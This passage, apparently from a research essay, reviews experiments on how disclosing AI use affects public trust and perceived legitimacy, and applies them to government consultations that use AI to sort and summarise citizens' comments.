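Readers who knew the source also liked the edited version best, and 55% chose it over the other two. Those who had to guess showed no clear preference. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about the source builds trust even in text written entirely by AI, but their figures give little support for the claim about AI text. Trust in the AI-written abstracts rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 for the other versions. On these numbers, disclosure helped when readers learned that a person had written the original.

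The difference between the columns also doesn't match the disclosure effect in a typical consultation. The readers who did not know the source had to look for signs of AI, and their comments show that they looked for odd phrasing instead of assessing the research. In that respect they resemble a public that already suspects AI. Most of these readers also had doctorates, and all had used language models. A ministry whose officials write a report and use AI to polish it might hope for a similar response, but a ministry that publishes a model's summary of 100,000 comments is closer to the bottom row.

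### Whether better models will reduce aversion

Better models could increase algorithm aversion simply because of how the term is defined. Someone who wanted human readers when software did the job badly starts to count as averse if she still wants them once it does the job well.

Her preference may weaken if she notices the improvement, but the meta-analysis suggests that this depends on the task. Among tasks with less need for personal treatment, the average preference for AI is 0.90 standard deviations higher when AI seems more capable. The difference is only 0.04 among tasks with more need for it, and slightly negative when eight outliers are excluded. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they cannot show what happens when AI gets better at one of them, but they suggest that progress will make people more willing to let software count duplicates and not much more willing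 to let it interpret a nurse's experience.

The underlying studies are also old for this purpose. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists included articles from 2000 to 2022, many of which tested formulas or robots. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, 42% described some form of mathematics, the most common kind of answer. People who talk to a chatbot every day may be less likely to think that software can only handle numbers.

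Evidence of change over time is hard to interpret. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a modest average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. It describes resistance to AI as "rapidly evolving" and "often an artifact of how researchers study it". Both could be true, because researchers in 2005 and 2025 tested different machines on different tasks, so the results could change without anyone's attitude changing. To find out whether attitudes are changing, researchers would have to show new groups of people the same summaries every few years, with the same human and AI labels.

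## Why admitting AI use can cost trust

People can be satisfied with a piece of work and still think less of the person who used software to do it. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical computer code and varied only the description of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. This differs from algorithm aversion, which is a judgement about the software rather than the person using it. A ministry could therefore convince everyone that its software sorts comments accurately and still lose trust by disclosing that it used the software.

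### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that participants had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) puts the number of participants at more than 5,000 and reports three of the results: students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using AI 20% less.

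*I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, which Schilke and Reimann wrote for the Mexican business school EGADE, describes experiments with tasks ranging from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. Participants included legal analysts, hiring managers, students and members of the public. The tasks also included grading, which is probably the closest to a consultation because a student, like a respondent, submits written work to an authority and hopes it will be read properly. The experiments also measured a disclosure effect, unlike most of the studies of hiring and medical advice.

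Schilke and Reimann also tried to remove the penalty with gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. Some wordings may do less damage than others, and *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that not every notice about AI in news lowers trust. But a ministry should not rely on the words "officials checked the results" to remove the penalty.

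In the experiments published in the journal OBHDP (2025), disclosing AI use also reduced trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. People may wonder why someone volunteers that they used AI and take it for a confession, but they can't read anything into the decision to disclose when a rule requires it of everyone. Since trust fell in both cases, people were probably reacting more to the AI use than to the admission.

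More surprisingly, the penalty remained when people already knew about the AI. In the earlier example of two invented publics, disclosure lowered trust in the ministry only a little when people already suspected AI, but real disclosures may lower it more. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing a practice draws attention to it and prompts people to ask whether it is proper. Someone may have assumed for years that governments use AI and start to mind only when a notice makes her think about it.

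The loss of trust varied with who was judging. When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, it was smaller among people who liked technology and people who thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear in either group. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no difference, so people who use AI themselves apparently still trust others less for using it. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

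### Broken expectations about effort

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people's expectation that a human did the work. When people learn otherwise, the conduct seems improper to them, and they hesitate to rely on someone who behaves improperly. Schilke and Reimann call this a loss of legitimacy. They define legitimacy as the perception that an action is desirable, proper or appropriate in its setting. This is narrower than the perceived legitimacy of a public decision, which also includes whether the losers should accept the result.

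Three of the 13 experiments tested whether disclosure affects trust through legitimacy. A second paper, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides judgements of legitimacy into three parts: whether the conduct is normal (cognitive), whether the person is doing the job properly (pragmatic), and whether the conduct is right and sincere (moral).

To find out what worries people about each part of legitimacy, the researchers asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who thought something about this was inappropriate explained why in writing. Their answers fitted the three parts well, partly because the researchers had defined each part before asking about it. The definition of the moral part, for example, included the word "sincere", and people then wrote about sincerity. The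 researchers disclose that ChatGPT scored the answers and that they checked its work. A ministry might use AI in a similar way to process objections to AI in a public consultation.

In the main experiment, 94 people took the role of warehouse workers and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed one of their colleagues. Some participants, chosen at random, saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15%. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the disclosure would be the less trusting about 63% of the time. The sample was small, so the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points.

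Participants also rated the director on one quality for each part of legitimacy.

| Part of legitimacy | Quality rated | A complaint from the written answers | Estimated trust lost through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | How typical his work practices are | "isn't normal or common practice" | 0.37 |
| Pragmatic | How committed he is to his job | "taking the easy route" | 0.63 |
| Moral | How authentic he is | "could be seen as insincere" | 0.52 |

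Each estimate in the last column is the product of two numbers. For commitment, the first is how much disclosure lowered the director's commitment rating, and the second is how much trust rose with each extra point on that rating among people who saw the same version. The three estimates come from separate analyses and overlap, so adding them would count some of the loss more than once.

The estimate for commitment, 0.63, is larger than the total fall in trust, 0.43, so among people who thought the director equally committed, those who saw the disclosure trusted him about 0.2 points more. That could be chance in such a small sample, but it would also fit with people giving the director some credit for honesty and taking away more for apparent laziness. Schilke told Ober that the benefit of openness "might be overshadowed by the penalty for what you revealed".

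These results support the explanation but don't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the disclosure, but they could only measure the three qualities, not manipulate them. A participant appalled that the director had used a chatbot to dismiss someone might have rated him lower on everything, including trust, without thinking about effort. Schilke and Reimann also propose that people first notice something unusual and then question the person's commitment and sincerity, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish this order.

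People also particularly want a human to have taken some trouble over a dismissal, and the penalty for using AI seems to depend on that expectation. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. People thought worst of those who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and minded much less about computer code and daily schedules. They took reduced effort as a sign that the person cared less. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), which analyses 990 evaluations of writing, likewise found the steepest falls for social and interpersonal texts. For a consultation, the penalty may depend on whether people see the work as matching comments to themes or as listening to the public.

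Dislike of delegation in general does not explain the results. In one of the experiments in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups (described in Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). A ministry might therefore lose more trust by giving comments to AI than to a contractor, even if its own officials read equally few of them.

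But Reif and colleagues also found that the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, and that frequent AI users were less likely to think others lazy for using it. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Schilke and Reimann's, in which frequent use made no difference. Reif's team measured perceived laziness, though, while Schilke and Reimann measured trust. Someone who uses AI every day may know that using it takes work and still not want to depend on what another person produces with it.

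Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink if AI use becomes routine, since people who see nothing unusual in it may never question anyone's commitment. *Inspired or entitled?* makes a similar point about offices, where knowing that someone uses AI reveals less about that person once it is standard practice. But people could get used to AI and still think some tasks deserve a person's attention. For example, hardly anyone today would find it strange that a busy man had a chatbot write his apology, but the person receiving it might still mind.

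### How a message can persuade when people trust its source less

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that seems to contradict all this. The researchers had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, after correcting any factual errors in the messages. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

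On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have reduced a message's effect by more than about a fifth. Messages with the AI label moved support 1.04 points less than those with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels did not detectably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. But older participants were less persuaded by messages with the AI label than by those with the human label.

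Among readers who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. But among readers who saw no label, 31% thought that AI had written the message and another 30% were unsure, which limited how much a label could change beliefs about who wrote it. The word "expert" may also have helped. The data are from 2024, and the researchers chose topics on which few people had strong views.

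Gallegos and colleagues did not ask how much readers trusted the source, so their experiment cannot show on its own that trust fell while persuasion did not. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes a study that comes closer to showing this. When people learned that AI had written some advice, they rated the source as less competent, but they thought no less of the advice and were as willing as before to use it.

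People need trust mainly for things they cannot check. Schilke and Reimann, for example, asked participants whether they would give the managing director an important task "even if I could not monitor his actions". Someone reading an argument for paying student athletes can judge it for herself, whoever wrote it. And if the penalty comes from a broken expectation of effort, people must have expected that effort from someone. The label on the argument named an AI model as the author and mentioned no official who should have written it instead, so the reader had nobody to be disappointed in.

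Labels matter when people have to take the content on trust. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph persuades people because they take it as a record of something that happened, and a label saying AI made the image removes that reason to believe it.

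The evidence on text is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews research in which an AI label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. But *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI did worse at changing intentions. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement, because people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it.

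A ministry that consults on AI in hospitals publishes both an argument for a new rule and an account of what respondents said. An AI label would probably do little to weaken the argument. The account is more like the photograph, because readers cannot easily check it. If the ministry discloses that AI wrote the account, readers may doubt both the account and the ministry. None of these experiments tested a summary of public comments, but the result for images seems a better guide to how readers would react to one than the result for policy messages.

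### From professors and firms to a public agency

People cannot replace their government as easily as a client can replace a graphic designer they no longer trust. This probably does not protect a ministry from losing trust, since trust fell in the experiments with professors and bosses, whom students and workers cannot easily leave either, but it does affect what people do next. Schilke and Reimann write that when trust falls, people share less information, discount guidance and spend more on monitoring. The nurse might answer the next consultation with a single line, or not at all, and the ministry would lose the detail it most needs. Opponents of the rule might also be quicker to challenge it.

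Participants in these experiments were mostly judging strangers, and knew little about them except that they had used AI. People already have opinions about their government, so one sentence about AI might change their trust less. How they interpret that sentence might also depend on those opinions. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. A respondent who already thinks consultations are a sham could take the disclosure as confirmation.

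A ministry can defend using AI in a way that a professor can't, because the public pays for the work that AI saves. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed people in Britain descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail assessments, run either by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government. This was an effect of how the work was done rather than of disclosing AI use, but it is the opposite of what the office experiments would suggest.

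The same descriptions, however, made people feel that they had less control. Other versions stressed that officials could not fully understand how the AI reached its decisions, that the government would find it hard to go back to human staff, or that citizens had no clear way to challenge a decision. These versions sharply reduced both trust and the sense of control. All three problems can arise in a consultation. Officials may be unable to explain why the software put a comment under one theme and not another, the ministry may no longer employ anyone who can analyse comments without it, and respondents rarely get a chance to object.

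Saving money can also sound like a poor reason for using AI. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) tested explanations for AI-generated news images on 1,171 people. All the images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, but people reacted better when the organisation said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it said it was cutting costs. Unlike a newsroom, which keeps what it saves, a government can spend its savings on something else the public wants, but the public may not believe in the savings. In the OECD's survey, only 42% of people were confident that government use of AI would reduce costs, and 35% that it would ensure fair treatment.

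People who hear that a ministry uses software to process comments infer that officials care less about what they have to say. Whether the ministry deserves to lose trust depends on what it did with the effort it saved. The inference is wrong if staff who used to read a sample of the comments can now read all the unusual ones because the software handles the rest, but it is right if the ministry cut the staff and nobody reads the unusual comments.

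## Experiments on AI handling citizens' input

A few researchers have tested situations closer to a consultation than the office experiments, telling people that AI would run a public discussion, filter comments on a regulation or draft a legislator's reply. The penalties they found for AI were small, between about 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations. Only one experiment found no penalty, and it had too few participants to detect one of that size. In Schilke and Reimann's small experiment, by contrast, trust in the managing director was nearly half a standard deviation lower.

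### Public discussions run by AI or by people

In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans about online deliberation, in which citizens discuss a political question before reaching a view. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, region and education, and the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks drawn at random from a list of twelve. Three descriptions attributed the task to "AI tools" and three to "human moderators". One task was to "summarize contributions and information to help participants gain an overview".

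After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated five statements about its quality, including "I trust this process" and "This makes it difficult for people like me to get their voices heard". The researchers reversed the scores for the latter and averaged all five. The average is fairly close to a measure of perceived legitimacy, since the statements cover fairness, trust and voice, but none covers accepting an unwelcome decision.

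Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). The share of ratings that showed interest in taking part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, and the share that put quality above the midpoint fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. In standard deviations, the drop was smaller for interest (0.15) than for quality (0.23) because people's answers varied more on interest.

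People were especially hesitant about using AI to process information and arguments, which includes summarising contributions, highlighting key arguments, mapping areas of agreement and aggregating opinions. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this odd, because experts consider AI better suited to summarising than to checking facts. It makes more sense if people care about individual treatment, as research on algorithm aversion suggests, because a summary can misrepresent the person who spoke, whereas the truth of a factual claim doesn't depend on who made it. This is a problem for ministries, because consultation software does the tasks that people are reluctant to give to AI.

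The survey measured a process effect, because every description named either AI or people. Each participant saw both kinds, which made the contrast easy to notice. Someone who reads a single notice about AI has no description of people doing the work to compare it with, and might react less strongly.

### Who stays away

The penalty varied with attitudes to AI but not with general attitudes to technology. People who found that technology saved them time were as put off by AI moderators as people who found it stressful. According to the full results in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's preprint, each extra point of perceived AI risk on a seven-point scale widened the gap in interest by 0.13 points. The gap narrowed by 0.07 for each extra point of perceived benefit, and by 0.10 for each extra point of belief that AI could have human qualities, such as a sense of humour or morals.

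Combining these figures shows how far individuals could differ from the average penalty of 0.30 points. Someone who is one standard deviation more sceptical than average on all three attitudes would be about 0.72 points less interested in an AI-run session than in a human-run one. Someone who is one standard deviation less sceptical on all three would prefer the AI-run session by about 0.12 points.

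More frequent use of AI narrowed the gap in interest by only 0.03 points for each point on the usage scale, and did not affect the gap in expected quality. This matches what Schilke and Reimann found, so a ministry can't count on the penalty fading as more people use chatbots.

The divide matters most when the consultation is about AI. In the same results, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more interested than others in a human-run session, other attitudes being equal, and slightly less interested in an AI-run one. If a government announces that AI will moderate a discussion of AI policy, it may put off the people most worried about AI, who might have joined a human-run one. The responses would then make the public look less worried about AI than it is. Weighting the responses by age or education would not fix this, because the divide doesn't follow age or education.

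The researchers also asked people who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI-run session to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. This appears to favour the instrumental account of voice over the relational one, although "distrust" could include both people who expect AI to make mistakes and people who feel that a machine should not judge their opinions.

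These results cover only what people said they would do. Income, education and young children at home made no difference to their interest, although people with little time or money usually take part less. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that such constraints matter only when people actually have to give up an evening. The AI penalty could likewise shrink or grow when the invitation is real. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue, reasonably, that their participants knew about as much as anyone who receives a real invitation, since few people have seen AI run a discussion. But an invitation to a discussion is easier to notice than a line about AI in a consultation's privacy notice, so disclosure in a consultation may deter fewer people than these figures suggest.

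### Filtering comments on a gun rule

Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking*, tested a task that agencies already give to software. In the second of their two experiments, 250 Americans read a shortened version of a real proposal on who counts as a gun dealer, from the federal bureau that regulates firearms. They then read public comments, and about half of the participants saw batches of duplicates from campaigns on both sides among them. Finally, 82 participants read that agencies use human reviewers to filter offensive, duplicate and irrelevant comments, 87 read that agencies use AI, and 81 read that they use both.

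Participants then rated the legitimacy of the resulting rule, their trust in the bureau, how much the bureau and the public could influence each other, and their intention to comment on such rules. The filtering method had no significant main effect. Andreu Perez and colleagues conclude that people should find AI filtering as acceptable as human filtering, as long as agencies describe what the AI does.

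A sample of 250 people is too small to support that conclusion. If ratings are measured in standard deviations, the gap between the averages of two groups of 82 and 87 people has a standard error of √(1/82 + 1/87), or 0.154. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the usual 5% threshold, plus 0.84 so that four samples in five reach it). The smallest penalty the experiment could reliably detect was therefore 2.8 × 0.154, or about 0.43 standard deviations.

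The German penalties were 0.15 and 0.23. If AI filtering had caused the bureau a penalty of either size, the experiment would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting the smaller and a one in three chance of detecting the larger. Detecting them reliably would take roughly 700 people per group for the smaller penalty and 300 for the larger. The researchers adjusted for political ideology and other characteristics, which makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but not nearly enough to make detection reliable.

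The result is evidence against a large penalty for AI filtering. If the penalty were half a standard deviation, the experiment would have had about a 90% chance of detecting it. This should somewhat reassure an agency that expects a strong backlash over a spam filter.

The lack of an average effect may also hide differences between groups. Before the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they saw a problem with gun ownership rights, felt involved in it and felt able to do something about it. Based on the answers, they classed 95 people as passive, 104 as aware and 51 as active. Taking the four ratings together, they found a significant three-way interaction between this classification, the presence of duplicate comments and the filtering method (F = 1.72, p < 0.05), so the effect of AI filtering seemed to depend on who was judging and whether they had seen the duplicates.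 For example, active people might welcome AI when they have just read a page of duplicates, while passive people object to it, and the two reactions would cancel out in the average.

That example is invented, because Andreu Perez and colleagues do not report which groups reacted in which direction. The interaction was not significant for intention to comment, which they tested separately. Their design divides 250 people among 18 combinations, about 14 in each. They cite a guideline of at least 20 per combination, which would have required 360 people. The interaction is a good reason not to conclude that AI makes no difference to anyone, but it is too weak for an agency to use in deciding which groups to worry about.

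The 51 active people matter most because they were the most likely to comment. Their intention to comment averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 2.33 among passive people. Dividing them among the three filtering methods leaves about 17 people per method, which is enough to detect only a difference of at least nearly one standard deviation. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the people who actually write to agencies.

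Everyone in the second experiment read something about filtering, so it too measured a process effect. The first experiment's 149 participants are a rough substitute for the missing comparison group, because they read the same proposal but nothing about how agencies filter comments. They rated the rule's legitimacy at 3.38 on average and their trust in the bureau at 2.93. In the second experiment the averages were 3.48 and 3.13, even though two thirds of participants had read that AI was involved. The researchers recruited the two samples separately, so differences this small mean little, but the averages show no sign of a sharp fall when an agency mentions AI.

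### Legislators' replies, with and without a label

Each member of the US House of Representatives represents about 747,000 people, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), and offices struggle to answer their mail. Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University directly tested how disclosing AI's role in the replies affects trust. Participants read replies to a constituent's letter and judged whether "the legislator can be trusted". The replies were generic form letters or were written by a person alone, a person with AI support, AI under human oversight, or AI alone. The same AI-made text appeared with and without a label, so only some participants learned that AI had been involved.

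Form letters earned the least trust. Replies made with AI earned much more, especially when a person had taken part. Combaz, Mas and colleagues (2024) add in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Enhance Legislative Engagement* that people preferred AI replies with human oversight even to replies a person had written individually. In a second experiment, Kreps and Jakesch compared good AI replies with irrelevant ones and concluded that poor output could damage trust in the legislator.

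The best figures on the size of the disclosure effect come from a companion paper, *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023). Fu, Newman and colleagues paid 120 people with an interest in politics to play legislative staff and answer letters on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Some wrote unaided, while others could edit full drafts by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, or ask it for single sentences. Another 1,000 people then rated whether the replies were "helpful and reasonable". Half of these readers saw the label "Elements of this reply were generated by an AI communication tool." on every reply made with AI. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

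| Reply | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Form letter | 0.24 | |
| Written by a person | 0.57 | |
| Drafted by AI, edited by a person | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Written by AI alone | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The label lowered ratings by 0.04 for edited drafts and by 0.06 for unedited ones. These effects are roughly 0.11 and 0.17 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics and about 500 ratings in each group. The effect for edited drafts could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The paper reports p = 0.07 for unedited drafts, but this looks like a misprint, because the test statistic of 2.67 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008.

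A legislator's office can send a form letter, pay someone to write each reply, or use AI and say so. AI replies scored lower with the label than without it. Even so, edited AI drafts with the label scored higher (0.65) than replies written by a person (0.57), and unedited AI replies with the label did about as well as human ones and far better than form letters.

The human-written replies were a low standard for comparison because they came from online workers answering unfamiliar letters, not experienced staff. GPT-3 was also a weak model by today's standards. A newer model would probably write better replies, but readers might mind the label just as much.

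The experiment also can't show whether human review softens the penalty. About three quarters of the words in the edited replies came from GPT-3, and in a quarter of cases the writer changed nothing. More importantly, edited and unedited replies carried the same label, so readers couldn't tell that a person had checked some of them.

The papers by Fu and colleagues and by Kreps and Jakesch should probably count as one piece of evidence. Kreps and Jakesch co-wrote both, and in both, each reader judged four of the same five kinds of reply. The readers may even have been the same people.

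People who had just used the AI drafts were keen to use them for their own email, but felt less comfortable with their legislators answering them that way. People seem to view AI differently when they receive what it writes, even when they know how useful it is. Purdue University reports that in a 2023 survey experiment on letters citizens write with AI, people expected legislators to pay such letters less attention but still supported using AI in political communication.

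For a ministry, the low score for form letters may matter more than the label. A respondent to a consultation usually gets an automatic acknowledgement or nothing. If AI wrote the nurse a reply that mentioned strong accents and dictation software, she might well trust the ministry more, even if the reply were labelled. But the reply would show only that software had processed her comment, and she could easily conclude that an official had considered it. Perceived legitimacy would then rise while normative legitimacy stayed the same. The GovLab similarly cautions that faster replies won't necessarily make members of Congress more willing to act on what people tell them.

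### Summaries that people can explore

*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) introduces VoicesView, a tool that finds and summarises public comments on an issue from council meetings, with citations to the originals. The researchers questioned 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle before and after they used the tool. The share who agreed that their own voice is heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%, and the share who thought that speakers at meetings stand up for issues they care about rose from 49% to 62%.

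Participants did not become more likely to believe that public comments influence the council's decisions. Seeing a neighbour make the same point can make people feel represented, but it isn't evidence that the council listened. The same division between respect and influence recurs throughout the research on voice.

The rise of 18 percentage points amounts to about 13 people, and the study had no comparison group. Reading the comments in a plain list might have worked as well, and people who try out a researcher's tool may guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Ten participants had doubts about such tools, including worries about political slant and the loss of human contact. Still, the result suggests that AI summaries don't always make people feel less heard, at least when they can look up the original comments. In an experiment at MIT, *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants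 likewise judged legitimacy partly by whether they could see how the group had reached its decision.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ less than their conclusions. The table puts the differences in ratings on a common scale, with negative numbers where people rated the AI version lower.

| Contrast | What people rated | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human moderators | Interest in taking part | −0.15 |
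| AI or human moderators | Expected quality | −0.23 |
| AI or human comment filter | Legitimacy, trust, mutual influence, intention to comment | Not significant (could reliably detect 0.43) |
| Edited AI reply, with or without label | Helpfulness | −0.11 |
| Unedited AI reply, with or without label | Helpfulness | −0.17 |

A true penalty of 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations would fit every row. Sample size alone could explain why one team reported a clear penalty and another reported none. The German survey collected 11,100 ratings, while the study comparing human and AI filtering of gun comments had 169 participants.

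The different tasks may also have produced real differences in reaction. The German participants imagined AI that summarised and weighed what people said, while the American participants read about AI that removed insults and duplicates. Andreu Perez and colleagues warn that people might be more critical of AI that summarises comments or writes messages. Their result therefore applies to filtering comments at the start of a consultation, and the German result is a better guide to the sorting and summarising that follow.

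Experience with AI also affects how people judge it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch contrast their findings with a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which participants in deliberation were more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation. People who judge an actual result can find that it is good, as the readers of the legislators' replies did. But researchers recruit and usually pay these participants, so their samples can include people who would have avoided a real discussion because it used AI. Both findings could be right if AI deters some people from taking part but satisfies many of those who do.

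Most people who answer consultations learn that AI will sort their comments, or has sorted them, but never see what it did with their own. They are closer to the German participants, who judged a description, than to people who read a reply. A good model won't win them over unless the ministry shows them results they can judge.

The largest difference between these experiments and a real consultation is that the participants had less at stake. The readers rated replies to someone else's letter, the Germans imagined a session, and the Americans read about a gun rule on which they had not commented. No participant wrote a comment, learned that software had read it, and then saw the decision go against them. People who lose tend to care most about procedure, so a small average penalty could hide a much larger one among them.

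Researchers could ask people to comment on a real proposal, then randomly tell them that officials read the comments, that AI sorted them, or nothing about how the comments were handled. After announcing the decision, they would ask both those who got the outcome they wanted and those who didn't whether they accept it. Detecting an average drop in acceptance of 0.15 standard deviations when AI is disclosed would take about 700 people in each group. Showing that the drop differed by that much between those who got their preferred outcome and those who didn't would take about four times as many.

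## What a disclosure says and what it lets people check

The Germans who read about AI moderators and the Americans who read about AI comment filters learned little more than that software would do a task. A ministry can explain much more and let people check the explanation. Suppose it has used AI to sort the responses to its consultation on AI in hospitals, including the nurse's comment about dictation software and strong accents. The table shows four kinds of notice it could publish, separately or together. Canada, for example, named the AI models it used on its consultation and mentioned its human reviewers.

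| Kind of notice | Example | What the nurse could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "We used AI to analyse responses." | Nothing |
| Human role | "Officials wrote the list of themes. AI matched responses to it, and officials could change any match." | Nothing, unless the ministry also publishes its records |
| Benefits and risks | "AI helped us analyse every response in two weeks. It can overlook unusual points." | Only whether the report came out on time |
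| Access | "Look up your response, see which themes we matched to it, and read what other people wrote." | How the ministry sorted her comment, and whether others agreed with her |

Nobody appears to have compared all four in a consultation. Most of the evidence comes from news, budgets and public services, and the best study of access concerns an online vote.

### The bare label

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 participants. In the first of two experiments, Americans rated 16 headlines for accuracy or for how likely they were to share them. Half the headlines were true, and some were written by people and the others by ChatGPT. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66% of the scale. The effect was similar whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written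 it. A "false" label lowered ratings by 9.33%, so readers took the AI label as a much milder warning.

Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. The label lowered the accuracy ratings of AI headlines by 0.21 points, which almost cancelled that advantage.

In the second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, readers who saw the label without an explanation apparently assumed that AI had done everything. The label lowered their ratings by 0.10 points, about the same as the 0.08-point drop among readers who were first told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no detectable effect on readers who were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources.

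The nurse could make the same mistake. If she reads only that the ministry "used AI to analyse responses", she might assume that no official chose the themes or read any comments. She would be right if the software did everything, but if officials did both, the ministry would lose trust over something it had not done, and a fuller notice could win that trust back.

A real notice would probably correct fewer people than the experiment did, because Altay and Gilardi made participants answer a question about the definition and then showed it to them again. Few people read a privacy notice that carefully. Altay and Gilardi also measured belief in headlines rather than trust in their publishers. The labels did not change participants' trust in news or journalists in general.

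### When more detail lowers trust

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that a longer notice reduced trust, although it should have helped if readers assume the worst. The researchers recruited 40 people at a research institute to read news articles in three sessions. The articles in the first session had no notice. In the other two, some participants saw a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The rest saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, mentioned that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

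The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15 but made no difference for political articles. The one-line notice did not lower trust. Half of the participants said they would subscribe to the outlet after the session without notices, compared with 28% after a session with detailed notices and 22% (four of 18 people) when the articles were mostly AI-written.

These results are compatible with Altay and Gilardi's. Their explanations led readers to imagine a smaller role for AI, whereas the detailed news notice listed jobs that readers might not have thought of, including "initial story development" and "factual synthesis". Detail may restore trust when people have overestimated the software's role and reduce trust when they have underestimated it. If so, a ministry would gain trust by explaining that its software only matched comments to themes, but lose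 trust by explaining that the software also proposed the themes and drafted the report.

The news study is too small to be conclusive. The session without notices always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the later drop. That problem does not affect the comparison between short and detailed notices, but the two groups compared had only 16 and 18 people. The researchers had excluded six people who did not notice or read a notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it.

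When the researchers showed participants both versions, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed one, and most of those who preferred the short one wanted to be able to request more detail. A ministry that chose the short notice to protect trust would be withholding information that most readers say they want. If the extra detail is accurate and makes people trust the ministry less, they may have trusted it too much before.

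### What the people in the process do

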